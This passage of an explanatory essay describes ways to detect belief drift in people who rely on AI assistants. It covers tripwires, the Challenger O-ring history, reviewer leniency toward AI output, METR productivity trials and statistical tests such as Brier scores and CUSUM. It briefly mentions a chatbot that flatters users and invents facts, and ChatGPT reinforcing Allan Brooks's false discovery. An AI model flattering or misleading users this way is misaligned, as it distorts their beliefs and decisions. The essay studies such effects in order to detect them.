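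The colleague also needs a way to decide what counts as new outside evidence. The bank in Ashraf and colleagues' experiment similarly had to decide what counted as an emergency. It released locked savings early only if the client produced a document such as a hospital bill or a death certificate, and in the first six months nobody used these exceptions. The colleague could likewise require a named study that she can read for herself, and not accept a general claim such as "the overall picture has become clearer".

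The second condition would have been met for Allan Brooks at least 47 questions before he stopped asking ChatGPT whether his discovery was real. But he might well have asked ChatGPT about the rule, as he did about his brother's warning. It would be safer for software to count the repeated questions and alert a colleague. The software would have to recognise the same question in different words, which language models can do, though with some errors.

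The third condition depends only on what the epidemiologist is about to do, such as issue a public warning about the additive. Nobody has to detect drift, so the condition works equally well whether her view changed in a day or over a year. It is also the easiest to enforce, because many irreversible steps already pass through an office that can delay them.

Two of these conditions resemble if-then rules that Lopez-Lopez and colleagues propose for four moments in AI use:

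- Before starting a task with real consequences, the user decides whether the AI is acting as a tool, an adviser or a brainstorming partner, and plans to consult an independent source.
- If a reply makes her feel very confident or seems unusually smooth, she asks for the strongest counterargument, or for the same content in another format.
- If she keeps rephrasing one question, or at a weekly review, she pauses or asks for alternatives and edge cases.
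- Before acting on the AI's advice, she makes an independent check in proportion to the stakes, and for high stakes she also waits for a minimum period.

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues have not tested any of these rules and list such tests as future work. Evidence from other fields is mixed. In the experiments by Doerflinger and colleagues, people escalated less when they had planned to stop and deliberate, but the traders ignored reminders of their own selling plans.

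The rules about acting look the most promising because someone else can see when they apply. The rule about feeling very confident depends on the user noticing her confidence and distrusting it when she is least inclined to. Its remedy also keeps her in the same conversation, where the assistant chooses the counterargument.

A tripwire also needs a rule about who may change it and when. The brokerage's customers could move their own limits while they were losing money, and most did so at the wrong time for their plans. The epidemiologist could allow changes only on fixed dates, with her colleague's agreement, and never while a review is open. Her colleague's agreement is not a complete safeguard, because whole organisations can reinterpret their limits, as NASA did before the Challenger disaster.

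### How many alarms would be false

Even a well-designed tripwire will mostly give false alarms if drift is rare. Suppose drift occurs in 2% of person-months, where a person-month is one person using an assistant for one month. Suppose also that a tripwire goes off in 80% of the months with drift and in 5% of the months without it. These figures are only illustrative. In 1,000 person-months,

- drift occurs in 20, and the tripwire goes off in 16 of them
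- no drift occurs in the other 980, and the tripwire goes off in 49 of them

Of the 65 alarms, 16 are correct, or about one in four. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The odds of drift before an alarm are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. An alarm is 16 times as likely with drift as without it (80% divided by 5%), so the odds after an alarm are 16 to 49.

An alarm therefore raises the probability of drift from 2% to 25%, which justifies investigating a belief but not reversing it. The confidence tripwire gives a false alarm when someone's rating rises considerably for a sound reason that doesn't count as new evidence, such as the epidemiologist finding an arithmetic error in an old study. If people returned to their earlier view after every alarm, the firm would undo about three justified changes for each case of drift it corrected.

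The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common drift is. The table keeps the same tripwire and changes only that rate.

| Person-months with drift | True alarms per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.6 | 49.9 | 3% |
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |

A firm of 200 people accumulates 1,000 person-months in five months, so at the 2% rate it would have 13 alarms a month. If each review took two hours, the firm would spend 26 hours a month on reviews, or about eight hours for each real case it found. That workload seems manageable. The greater danger is that reviewers who find nothing three times out of four will start to approve everything.

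A short check before each full review would save time. Suppose a colleague spends 15 minutes on each alarm, passes on 80% of the real cases and dismisses 80% of the false alarms. About 13 real cases and 10 false alarms would then go to a full review, so more than half of the full reviews would find drift. The total time would fall by about half, but the check would miss another three cases. This assumes that the colleague's mistakes are independent of the tripwire's, which may not be true if she uses the same assistant.

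The firm could also raise the threshold, but then it would catch drift later. The epidemiologist drifts five points a month, so she would set off a 20-point tripwire in May and a 30-point one in July, when she has already reached 80%.

The firm could learn what share of its alarms are right by recording what each review found. Finding out how many cases the tripwire misses would be much harder. In this example, the 935 person-months without an alarm contain four cases of drift, so the firm would have to review about 234 of those months for each case it found.

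## Challenger's O-rings and limits that moved

Reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong may gradually accept more, and a whole organisation can do the same without deciding to lower its standards. NASA accepted growing damage to the seals on its shuttle boosters for four years. On 28 January 1986, one of those seals failed, destroying Challenger and killing all seven people aboard.

Each booster was a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed every joint, with the second as a backup. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. When it did, both raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission.

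### Four years of accepted damage

| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a ring on the second shuttle flight | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| 1982 | Tests showed that the backup ring might not seal once the joint bent under pressure | Reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule that required one |
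| February 1984 | Rings in two joints had eroded on one flight | Accepted erosion up to a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches, because a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in a laboratory |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, at 53°F, gas got past main rings and heated a backup ring for the first time | Judged this undesirable but acceptable |
| June 1985 | A main ring from an April flight had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had eroded too | Imposed a launch constraint in July, then waived it for six flights in a row |

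The 0.171 inches was almost twice the calculated maximum. Engineers thought the leak test on that joint, near the booster's nozzle, had used too little pressure to reveal a faulty seal, so they raised the pressure. But NASA kept relying on similar calculations for the joints between segments. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out that a failed prediction for one kind of joint should have cast doubt on predictions for the other.

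The launch constraint was a tripwire that, by NASA's definition, blocked launches until someone had fixed the problem or shown that it would not occur on the next flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, imposed the constraint and also waived it. He told the Commission that it obliged him to address the problem at the review before each flight. Senior shuttle managers did not know about the constraint. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem, although nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who proposed this, explained, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. Mulloy later called the closure an error.

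According to the Commission's records, seven flights before the Challenger disaster returned safely with damage in the joints between booster segments. Each safe return was only weak evidence that the shuttle could tolerate the damage. Suppose such damage would destroy either one flight in 20 or one in 1,000. The chance of seven safe returns is 0.95⁷, or 70%, in the first case and 0.999⁷, or 99%, in the second. The seven returns should therefore have multiplied the odds in favour of the lower risk by only about 1.4.

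### The chart without the undamaged flights

On the evening of 27 January, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers held a teleconference with NASA. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, the coldest the shuttle had flown. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, argued that cold rubber would seal the joint more slowly. When NASA asked him to quantify the risk, he said he couldn't. Someone also pointed out that gas had leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F.

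The managers looked only at the temperatures of flights with O-ring damage. The joint temperatures on those seven flights were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, which show no obvious pattern. The Commission later added the flights without damage.

| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with damage between segments |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

One of the 20 warmer flights lost its boosters at sea, so engineers could inspect only 23 flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250.

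A possible confounder is the leak test between segments. NASA raised its pressure in early 1984, and the higher pressure could blow holes in the protective putty and let hot gas through. All four cold flights came after that change. But among the 15 flights tested at the higher pressure, damage appeared on all four cold flights and only two of the 11 warmer ones. Chance alone would put all the cold flights in the damaged group about once in 90 times. These calculations slightly overstate the evidence because they use a temperature cutoff chosen after seeing the data, but they still show that the engineers had better evidence than they managed to present. The joint temperature at Challenger's launch was 31°F, far below anything in the table.

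George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, called the recommendation appalling but said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about 30. According to the Rogers Commission, Boisjoly and a colleague kept objecting, and a senior manager told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching. The Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

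Lund explained afterwards that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that the boosters were ready to fly. That night its staff tried to prove that the boosters would fail, and could not. He realised only days later that the burden of proof had switched. "I should have detected that, but I did not," he said.

### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the accident as a case of misconduct. The Commission's report had suggested to her that managers had knowingly gambled with lives, she told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025), but the original documents changed her mind. Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), argued that engineers and managers had come to believe sincerely that the damage was safe. She called the process the normalization of deviance. Her later chapter, Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Cultures*,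 describes how it works:

1. Engineers find something the design does not allow. This causes little alarm, because an experimental vehicle returns from every flight with problems of some kind.
2. They study the damage, calculate that the part could survive more, and accept it. Their decision becomes a precedent.
3. The next flight has less damage or none, so they conclude that they understand the problem or have fixed it.
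4. When worse damage appears, they attribute it to unusual circumstances. After the flight at 53°F, Thiokol noted that the cold spell had been the worst in Florida's history.
5. The damage becomes so common that it seems to show the machine working as predicted.
6. Reviewers higher up depend on the same engineers for their information, so they approve the conclusion instead of testing it.

Vaughan calls the last part structural secrecy, which can happen without anyone hiding anything. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis of ring damage shrank to a single chart by the time it reached NASA's top review, and the chart did not mention temperature.

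The Commission put more weight on pressure and on managers' choices. It concluded that Thiokol reversed its advice at NASA's urging, against the views of its own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. It also described a plan for 24 flights a year by 1990, although nine flights in 1985 had already strained the programme. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette because people lowered their standards after getting away with the risk the last time.

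In *System Effects*, Vaughan argues that the pressure worked partly by shaping what people thought was safe. NASA stopped flights to fix problems that it recognised as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, which is hard to explain if managers cared only about the schedule. But her account fits the early years better than the last few months, when some of those involved had noticed the problem and could not get anyone to act. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned his superiors in writing that the joint could cause loss of life. In October Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, began a report on the slow progress of repairs with the word "HELP!" By December Ebeling was telling colleagues that the company should ship no more boosters until it had fixed the joint, though he admitted that he had not told the right people.

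### What each account implies for detection

If Vaughan is right, interviews and searches for broken rules will reveal little of the drift, because people believe in the current standard and follow the procedures. An observer has to compare today's limit with the original one, as with the epidemiologist's monthly ratings. NASA's original limit allowed no O-ring erosion.

If pressure is the main cause, the observer should look for people who already disagree. Warning signs would include objections that never reach the decision-maker and waivers granted by someone also responsible for the schedule.

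Private estimates of risk could help distinguish unspoken or ignored concerns from normalization. If staff privately think the work is much riskier than the official position implies, they are probably keeping quiet or going unheard. If they agree with an official position that has moved far from the baseline, normalization is more likely. Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher risks and managers the lower ones. Because he asked after the accident, hindsight may have raised the engineers' estimates.

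Records help only if people enter the right things in them. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, discovered after the accident that the booster project had not classed ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never appeared in the log meant to bring problems to his office. NASA then built better systems for tracking anomalies, but in 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia after foam from the fuel tank struck a wing. Engineers had classed foam damage as a maintenance matter from the beginning. According to Vaughan, those who became worried during Columbia's last flight also had to prove that it was unsafe.

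### Categories that change with what people see

Standards can also move without deadlines or managers. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), the psychologist David Levari and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. Half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout for one group, while for a second group that share began to fall after the first 200 dots and eventually reached 6%. As blue dots became rarer, the second group started calling dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

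The change occurred even when Levari and colleagues warned people that blue dots would become rarer, or asked them to be consistent and paid them for it. They found the same pattern when people judged whether faces looked threatening and whether research proposals were ethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected ambiguous ones that they would previously have allowed.

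The effect also ran in reverse, with people calling fewer of the ambiguous dots blue when blue dots became more common. This is closer to the Challenger case, in which damage became more frequent and less of it counted as a problem. However, NASA's engineers relied more on measurements and calculations than on judgement by eye.

This matters for anyone who monitors an AI system by counting how many of its answers reviewers reject. If bad answers become rare, reviewers may start rejecting borderline answers they used to pass. If the system gets worse, they may become more lenient. In both cases, the rejection rate would change less than the quality of the answers.

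Giving reviewers feedback on their accuracy could push them the other way. In a 2021 study, *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues told some participants after every answer whether it was right. As blue dots became rarer, these participants became less willing to call ambiguous dots blue. Reviewers who get prompt feedback might therefore miss more rare errors, so an organisation cannot assume it knows which way its reviewers' standards will move.

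### Measuring drift in the review of AI output

An organisation may also check AI outputs less as they keep passing review. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that new users of its coding tool let it act without their approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. But experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They may have replaced step-by-step approval with a reasonable habit of watching and stepping in. The differences may also partly reflect who kept using the tool.

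Less checking can make an AI system look better than it is. Suppose the epidemiologist's laboratory receives 200 study summaries a month from its assistant, 5% of them contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the summaries they check. They find 200 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 8 errors a month if they check every summary, but only two if they check a quarter of them. A chart of errors found would show a 75% fall even though the assistant had not changed, and the laboratory might take this as a reason to check even less. Like the shuttle managers' comparison, the chart leaves out the cases needed to interpret the count.

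Some changes in standards are improvements. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), the computer scientist Shreya Shankar and colleagues studied nine practitioners as they graded a language model's outputs. The practitioners added criteria when they met new kinds of mistakes, and reinterpreted existing criteria to fit how the model behaved. The researchers called this criteria drift and argued that people cannot settle all their criteria before seeing some outputs. Adding a criterion after discovering a new kind of error is learning, but relaxing one only because the model keeps failing it is closer to what happened with the O-rings.

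Four measures would make such changes visible:

| Measure | Possible sign of drift | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that someone checks | It falls although nobody decided to lower it | Reviewers have moved their effort to riskier work |
| Overrides, meaning outputs that reviewers reject or substantially change, per 100 checked | They fall, but reviewers also miss more errors planted as a test | The AI system has improved |
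| Waivers granted, and requests for waivers refused | The same rule gets waiver after waiver, and nobody ever refuses | The rule was a bad one and needs rewriting |
| Old outputs that reviewers grade again without knowing their age or first grade | They pass work that they once rejected | They have learned that the old criterion was too strict |

The regrading test is the most direct because the outputs stay the same, so only the reviewers' judgement can have changed. The laboratory could save 100 summaries from January, including many borderline ones, and mix them with new work in July. It would have to remove dates and any formatting that revealed their age.

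Suppose reviewers passed 60 of the 100 summaries in January and 80 in July. If 24 changed from fail to pass and four from pass to fail, the standard has almost certainly loosened. Ordinary inconsistency would produce about as many changes in each direction, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

Someone who does not use the assistant could check those 24 summaries against the original studies to find out whether the July standard is worse. If most contain serious errors, the reviewers have drifted, but if most are sound, the laboratory was probably too strict in January.

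## Prediction logs, a trial of AI coding tools and tests for drift

A laboratory can regrade old summaries because it still has them. A belief about how much an assistant helps is harder to check, because nobody sees how the same week would have gone without it. In 2025 the research organisation METR tested such beliefs in a randomised trial. Experienced programmers thought AI had cut their working time by about 20%, but it had added 19%.

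For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. They could choose any AI tool, and mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

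| Source of the estimate | Effect of allowing AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecasting the result | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecasting the result | 38% less |
| The developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| The developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measurement | 19% more |

The developers' forecast was off by 43 percentage points, and several months of experience moved it by only four. This shows that long use of a tool may fail to correct a mistaken belief about it. It is not a case of drift, because the developers' belief hardly changed.

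The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they were not poor judges of their work in general. They had also reported the actual times themselves, so their own records contained the evidence of the slowdown. But each developer did about 15 tasks, each only once, either with AI or without it. The slowdown became visible only when the researchers compared the two groups.

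### Later measurements

The measured slowdown is now out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports the results of that experiment, which cover 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, alongside the original result.

| Developers | Time per task with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
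|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Ten who returned, late 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new recruits, late 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR considers the newer figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it cannot say by how much.

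Newer models have widened the difference further. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. All participants had AI, so the pilot does not measure the total effect of using it.

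People's perceived gains from AI have grown too. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents thought AI had increased the value of their work by less, with median estimates between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 result.

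No recent measurement is good enough to show how far these impressions are from the truth. The 2025 figure is also a poor guide for any particular team, which would have to measure its own. According to *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, if effects varied between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics, repeats of the trial could plausibly find anything from 55% less time to 193% more.

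### Brier scores and forecasting tournaments

The epidemiologist can measure her beliefs in a similar way if she keeps a prediction log. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no claim that she rated at probability p, it is

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. Lower scores are better. A rating of 80% scores 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false, while a rating of 50% always scores 0.25.

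If claims of a certain kind come true with frequency q, her average score for rating them all at p will be

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term reflects how unpredictable the claims are, and the second is the penalty for rating them wrongly. She gets the best average score by reporting the true frequency, so she gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging.

Suppose she used to rate a set of claims at 50%, which gives an average score of 0.25, and now rates them at 80%. If she has learned, 80% of them will come true and her average will improve to 0.16. If her confidence grew but her knowledge did not, half will come true and her average will worsen to 0.34.

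With 40 such claims, about 32 should come true after pure learning and 20 after pure drift, so she could usually tell the two apart. Partial drift is much harder to detect. If 70% of the claims she rates at 80% come true, she would need about 140 resolved claims for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Both calculations assume that the claims are independent, which ten claims about the same trial would not be.

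Much of the evidence on such scores comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The psychologist Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training, which included advice to start from how often similar events had happened, improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with untrained forecasters. Both groups were scored, so the comparison doesn't show whether keeping score helps. Many of the questions resolved within months, which gave forecasters much faster feedback than the epidemiologist will get about the additive.

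### What to write in the log

A usable log has to record more than a probability. The table shows one entry that the epidemiologist might make in January and complete in March.

| Field | Entry | Why she needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The autumn trial will report more bowel inflammation in people who ate the additive | A colleague can tell whether it came true |
| Probability | 65% | She can score it |
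| Reasons | Two large cohort studies. Did not count surveys of fewer than 500 people | She can later see whether her standards have changed |
| Resolution | The trial's main result, by 31 December. A colleague decides | She cannot reinterpret the claim afterwards |
| Access | The coin toss allowed the assistant | She can compare this claim with others |
| Assistant's view | 80%, which she first saw on 3 March | She can test for later movement towards it |

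The coin toss copies METR's design. She writes the claims first, then tosses a coin for each one to decide whether she may discuss it with her assistant. If she chose for herself, she would probably take the hardest or most interesting claims to the assistant, and any difference between the discussed and undiscussed claims might reflect that choice.

The comparison claims also need to be some distance from the topics she discusses with the assistant. If she discusses the additive every morning, her ratings of other claims about food and bowel disease may change too, even if she never mentions those claims. Both sets of ratings would then have moved, so comparing them would show little difference. Claims from another part of her field would be safer, but they are less likely to resemble the ones she cares about.

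Once a month she should rate the open claims again, in a new order and without seeing her earlier ratings. If she saw them, she might repeat them to be consistent or adjust them only slightly. A colleague or a simple script can keep the file. Having the ratings in writing also protects the eventual scores from hindsight bias.

With the old answers hidden, some of the change between two ratings is noise, because people rarely give exactly the same probability twice. She can estimate how much by rating some claims twice within a few days, without using the assistant in between.

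### Testing for an average shift

The simplest test is whether her ratings have moved in one direction on average. She should count movement away from 50% as positive, because if she has grown more confident in everything she already believed, her ratings will have risen on claims she favoured and fallen on claims she doubted, and the raw changes could average to zero. It also helps to take two baseline ratings a few days apart, using the first to decide which way she leaned and the second to measure the change. Extreme first ratings tend to soften when repeated, and with a single baseline this would partly hide any growth in confidence.

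Suppose she re-rates 40 claims, and noise alone gives the changes a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The standard error of the average change is

10 / √40 ≈ 1.6 points

By the usual 5% standard, she can call the shift real if the average is more than about 3.1 points from zero.

| True average shift | Chance that the test detects it |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 24% |
| 3 points | 47% |
| 4 points | 72% |
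| 5 points | 89% |

She would have an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of about 4.4 points. Her rating of the additive rose by 30 points, and the test would easily detect a shift that large across all her ratings. But if only a tenth of it, or 3 points, carried over to the claims in her log, she would miss it more often than not.

One person's log becomes more precise with more claims, much as a firm's survey does with more people. But a piece of news or an unusually cheerful morning can move many ratings at once, and adding claims doesn't fix that. A comparison set does, because the news or the mood should affect both sets. Splitting the claims makes the estimate less precise, however. If she uses the assistant for 20 claims and not for the other 20, the standard error of the difference doubles to 3.2 points, and the smallest shift she can reliably detect doubles to about 9. She would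 need 160 claims in total to get back to 4.4.

### Adding up small deviations

If she repeats the test every week, she can also combine the weeks. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a method from factory quality control for noticing small shifts that persist. For each week t, she takes the average change from the baseline, in the direction she is watching, and divides it by its standard error to get a number x_t. She starts with S₀ = 0 and calculates

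S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

She raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit h. Subtracting k each week keeps ordinary noise from building up, and not letting S_t fall below zero stops a run of low weeks from cancelling a later rise. Bourazas (2026) advises in *Statistical Process Control* setting k to half the shift that the user wants to detect. A common choice is k = 0.5 and h = 5, both in standard errors.

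Suppose her first nine weekly values are 0.9, 1.2, −0.3, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.5. The sum is then 0.4, 1.1, 0.3, 1.3, 1.9, 2.2, 3.3, 4.2 and 5.2, so the alarm goes off in the ninth week. A simpler rule, which raises an alarm only when a single value is more than three standard errors from zero, would not have raised one in those nine weeks.

*Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a guide from the statistical software maker JMP, compares how long the two methods take on average to signal a shift. The table applies the guide's figures to a log in which she re-rates ten claims a week, which makes one standard error 3.2 points.

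| True shift | Average weeks to an alarm, three-standard-error limit | Average weeks to an alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the alarm is false | 370 | 465 |
| 0.8 points | 281 | 139 |
| 1.6 points | 155 | 38 |
| 3.2 points | 44 | 10 |
| 6.3 points | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 9.5 points | 2.0 | 2.6 |

These figures are for a two-sided chart, which keeps one sum for rises and another for falls. CUSUM would take about nine months to detect a shift of 1.6 points, while the simple limit would take about three years. The simple limit is slightly faster for very large shifts, so she could use both and accept a few more false alarms.

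The table is for a shift that happens all at once and then stays constant. A shift that grows slowly would take longer to detect, counting from when it began. The figures also depend on each week's noise being independent. If she keeps re-rating the same claims, an error in a claim's baseline rating will affect every later comparison, so she should average several baseline ratings before she starts.

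A CUSUM alarm goes off when a numerical threshold is crossed, which can result from learning as well as drift. Five good trials in a row could trigger it. She can come closer to detecting drift by applying CUSUM to resolved claims, with x_t as the gap between her confidence and the share of claims that came true. That gap should average zero however much she learns. But single outcomes are very noisy. Outcomes for claims rated at 80% have a standard deviation of 40 points, so ten points of overconfidence is only a quarter of a standard deviation. The standard CUSUM would need about 139 resolved claims to detect it, according to JMP's figures.

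### Movement and uncertainty

A third test uses the whole path of her ratings and does not require the claims to resolve. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that a person who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be growing more certain. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in her probability, and uncertainty by p(1 − p). This is also the Brier score that someone expects when she rates a claim at p. For anyone who updates correctly by Bayes' rule,

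expected movement = expected fall in p(1 − p)

The result follows from Reflection, which requires today's probability to equal the average of the probabilities you might hold tomorrow. Over one step from p to p′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − p′). Under Reflection, p′ equals p on average, so the difference is zero on average.

Suppose the epidemiologist's rating rises from 0.5 to 0.6, then 0.7, then 0.8. Movement is 3 × 0.1² = 0.03. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.16, a drop of 0.09. Her movement is only a third of what would be expected for that drop, which could happen if she interpreted every new study in favour of what she already believed.

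But a perfect reasoner could easily follow the same path. Suppose that each month there is some chance that a decisive study will rule the hypothesis out. Every month without such a study is mild evidence in its favour, so her rating creeps upward until a refutation sends it to zero. With suitable chances of refutation, her possible paths are these:

| Path | Probability | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
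|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 62.5% | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 0.5, 0 | 16.7% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5, 0.6, 0 | 11.9% | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0 | 8.9% | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The smooth path is the most likely one, and the occasional collapse makes the averages equal. Nobody can tell from the smooth path alone whether she was ready to drop the hypothesis if it were refuted.

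When someone tracks many claims, a lack of sharp falls in her ratings becomes evidence that she is updating incorrectly. Whatever the source of her evidence, a Bayesian who starts at 50% has at most a 62.5% chance of reaching 80%, because her expected rating has to stay at 50% and no rating can fall below zero. If ten independent claims all climbed from 50% to 80%, the chance of that under correct updating would be at most 0.625¹⁰, or about 0.9%.

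Small changes in a forecast are not by themselves a sign of drift. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues reported in 2020 that accurate forecasters in the geopolitical tournament tended to change their probabilities often and by small amounts. When Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 3,408 of the tournament's forecasters, they found that beliefs moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People who overreacted in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half. Such excess movement is the opposite of a smooth drift towards certainty, so an organisation should look for both.

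How often she rates a claim affects what the test can find. If she had recorded only 50% in January and 80% in July, movement and the fall in uncertainty would both be 0.09, and nothing would look wrong. With monthly ratings that rise by five points, movement is only 0.015, clearly less than the 0.09 fall in uncertainty.

Noise can hide this drift, however. If it gives each change a standard deviation of 10 points, it adds an average of 0.01 to her measured movement at every step, or 0.06 over six months. The total would then average 0.075, close to the 0.09 expected under the test, and noise would have hidden most of the evidence of drift. She should subtract her own estimate of the noise from the total before comparing it with the expected figure.

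Augenblick and Rabin also advise against using their usual statistical test until total movement across all paths reaches at least 3. That would take 100 unresolved paths at 0.03 each. Claims that resolve are more useful because the final jump to 0 or 1 counts as movement. Forty claims that start at 50% and resolve should produce total movement of about 10.

The test can also miss drift that sycophancy causes. It checks whether a person's updates are consistent with each other, so someone who reasons correctly from a false belief about where her evidence comes from can pass. Users in Batista and Griffiths's model would pass, because their average belief does not change. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, the test could detect a problem. A user at 60% expects to hear a favourable fact 52% of the time, but she hears one 60% of the time from a chatbot that always flatters and can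 invent facts. Her beliefs would tend to move away from 50%, with too little movement for the certainty she gains. Adding the true outcome to the end of each path helps in both cases, because a user who was wrongly certain then shows a large final change in belief.

### Moving towards an informed adviser

People who learn from a well-informed assistant move towards its views, so an organisation can't identify drift just by checking whether people's beliefs have moved towards their assistant's. A firm that flagged every employee whose ratings moved closer to a good assistant's would flag the people who had learned the most from it.

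Whether the epidemiologist could have predicted her move toward the assistant's view depends on when she learned that view. Suppose she rates a claim at 50% before learning that her assistant puts it at 80%. She thinks the assistant is often right, considers its reasons and moves to 65%. She could not have predicted this change, because for all she knew the assistant might have said 20%. Someone who already knew both numbers could have predicted it, but only by using information she lacked.

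From then on, she knows the assistant's view. Her 65% should already allow for how reliable the assistant is, and for the fact that it will probably go on producing arguments for its view. New evidence may still move her either way, but she should not expect it to move her towards 80%. If a is the assistant's known view, p is her rating after she has weighed it and p′ is her next rating, then correct updating requires that, on average,

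(a − p)(p′ − p) = 0

Augenblick and Rabin note that a test of this form probably has more power than their main one to detect movement towards a known position. Suppose that over three months her ratings on 40 claims move an average of five points closer to views she had already weighed. If the standard error is 1.6 points, chance would seldom produce a shift that large.

She needs two ratings after considering the assistant's view, one to calculate the gap and another as the baseline for measuring later change. If she used the same rating for both, noise would make her appear to move towards the assistant even if her beliefs had not changed. A rating that happened to fall too far from the assistant's would usually be followed by a closer one.

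Predictable movement means that she made a mistake, but it doesn't show when. She may have given the assistant too little weight in March and corrected this by June, and so learned late. Or she may have weighed it properly in March and then let repetition sway her. Both are plausible, because people err in both directions. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. The epidemiologist might therefore respond too little when the assistant shows her a large trial, and too much to the hundred small remarks that follow.

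She can find out whether she learned or drifted by scoring both sets of ratings once the claims resolve. If the June ratings have better Brier scores, the change was mostly learning, and if the March ratings do, she drifted. The comparison set of claims she never discussed with the assistant also helps, since she would know more about those by June too.

### What a log can miss

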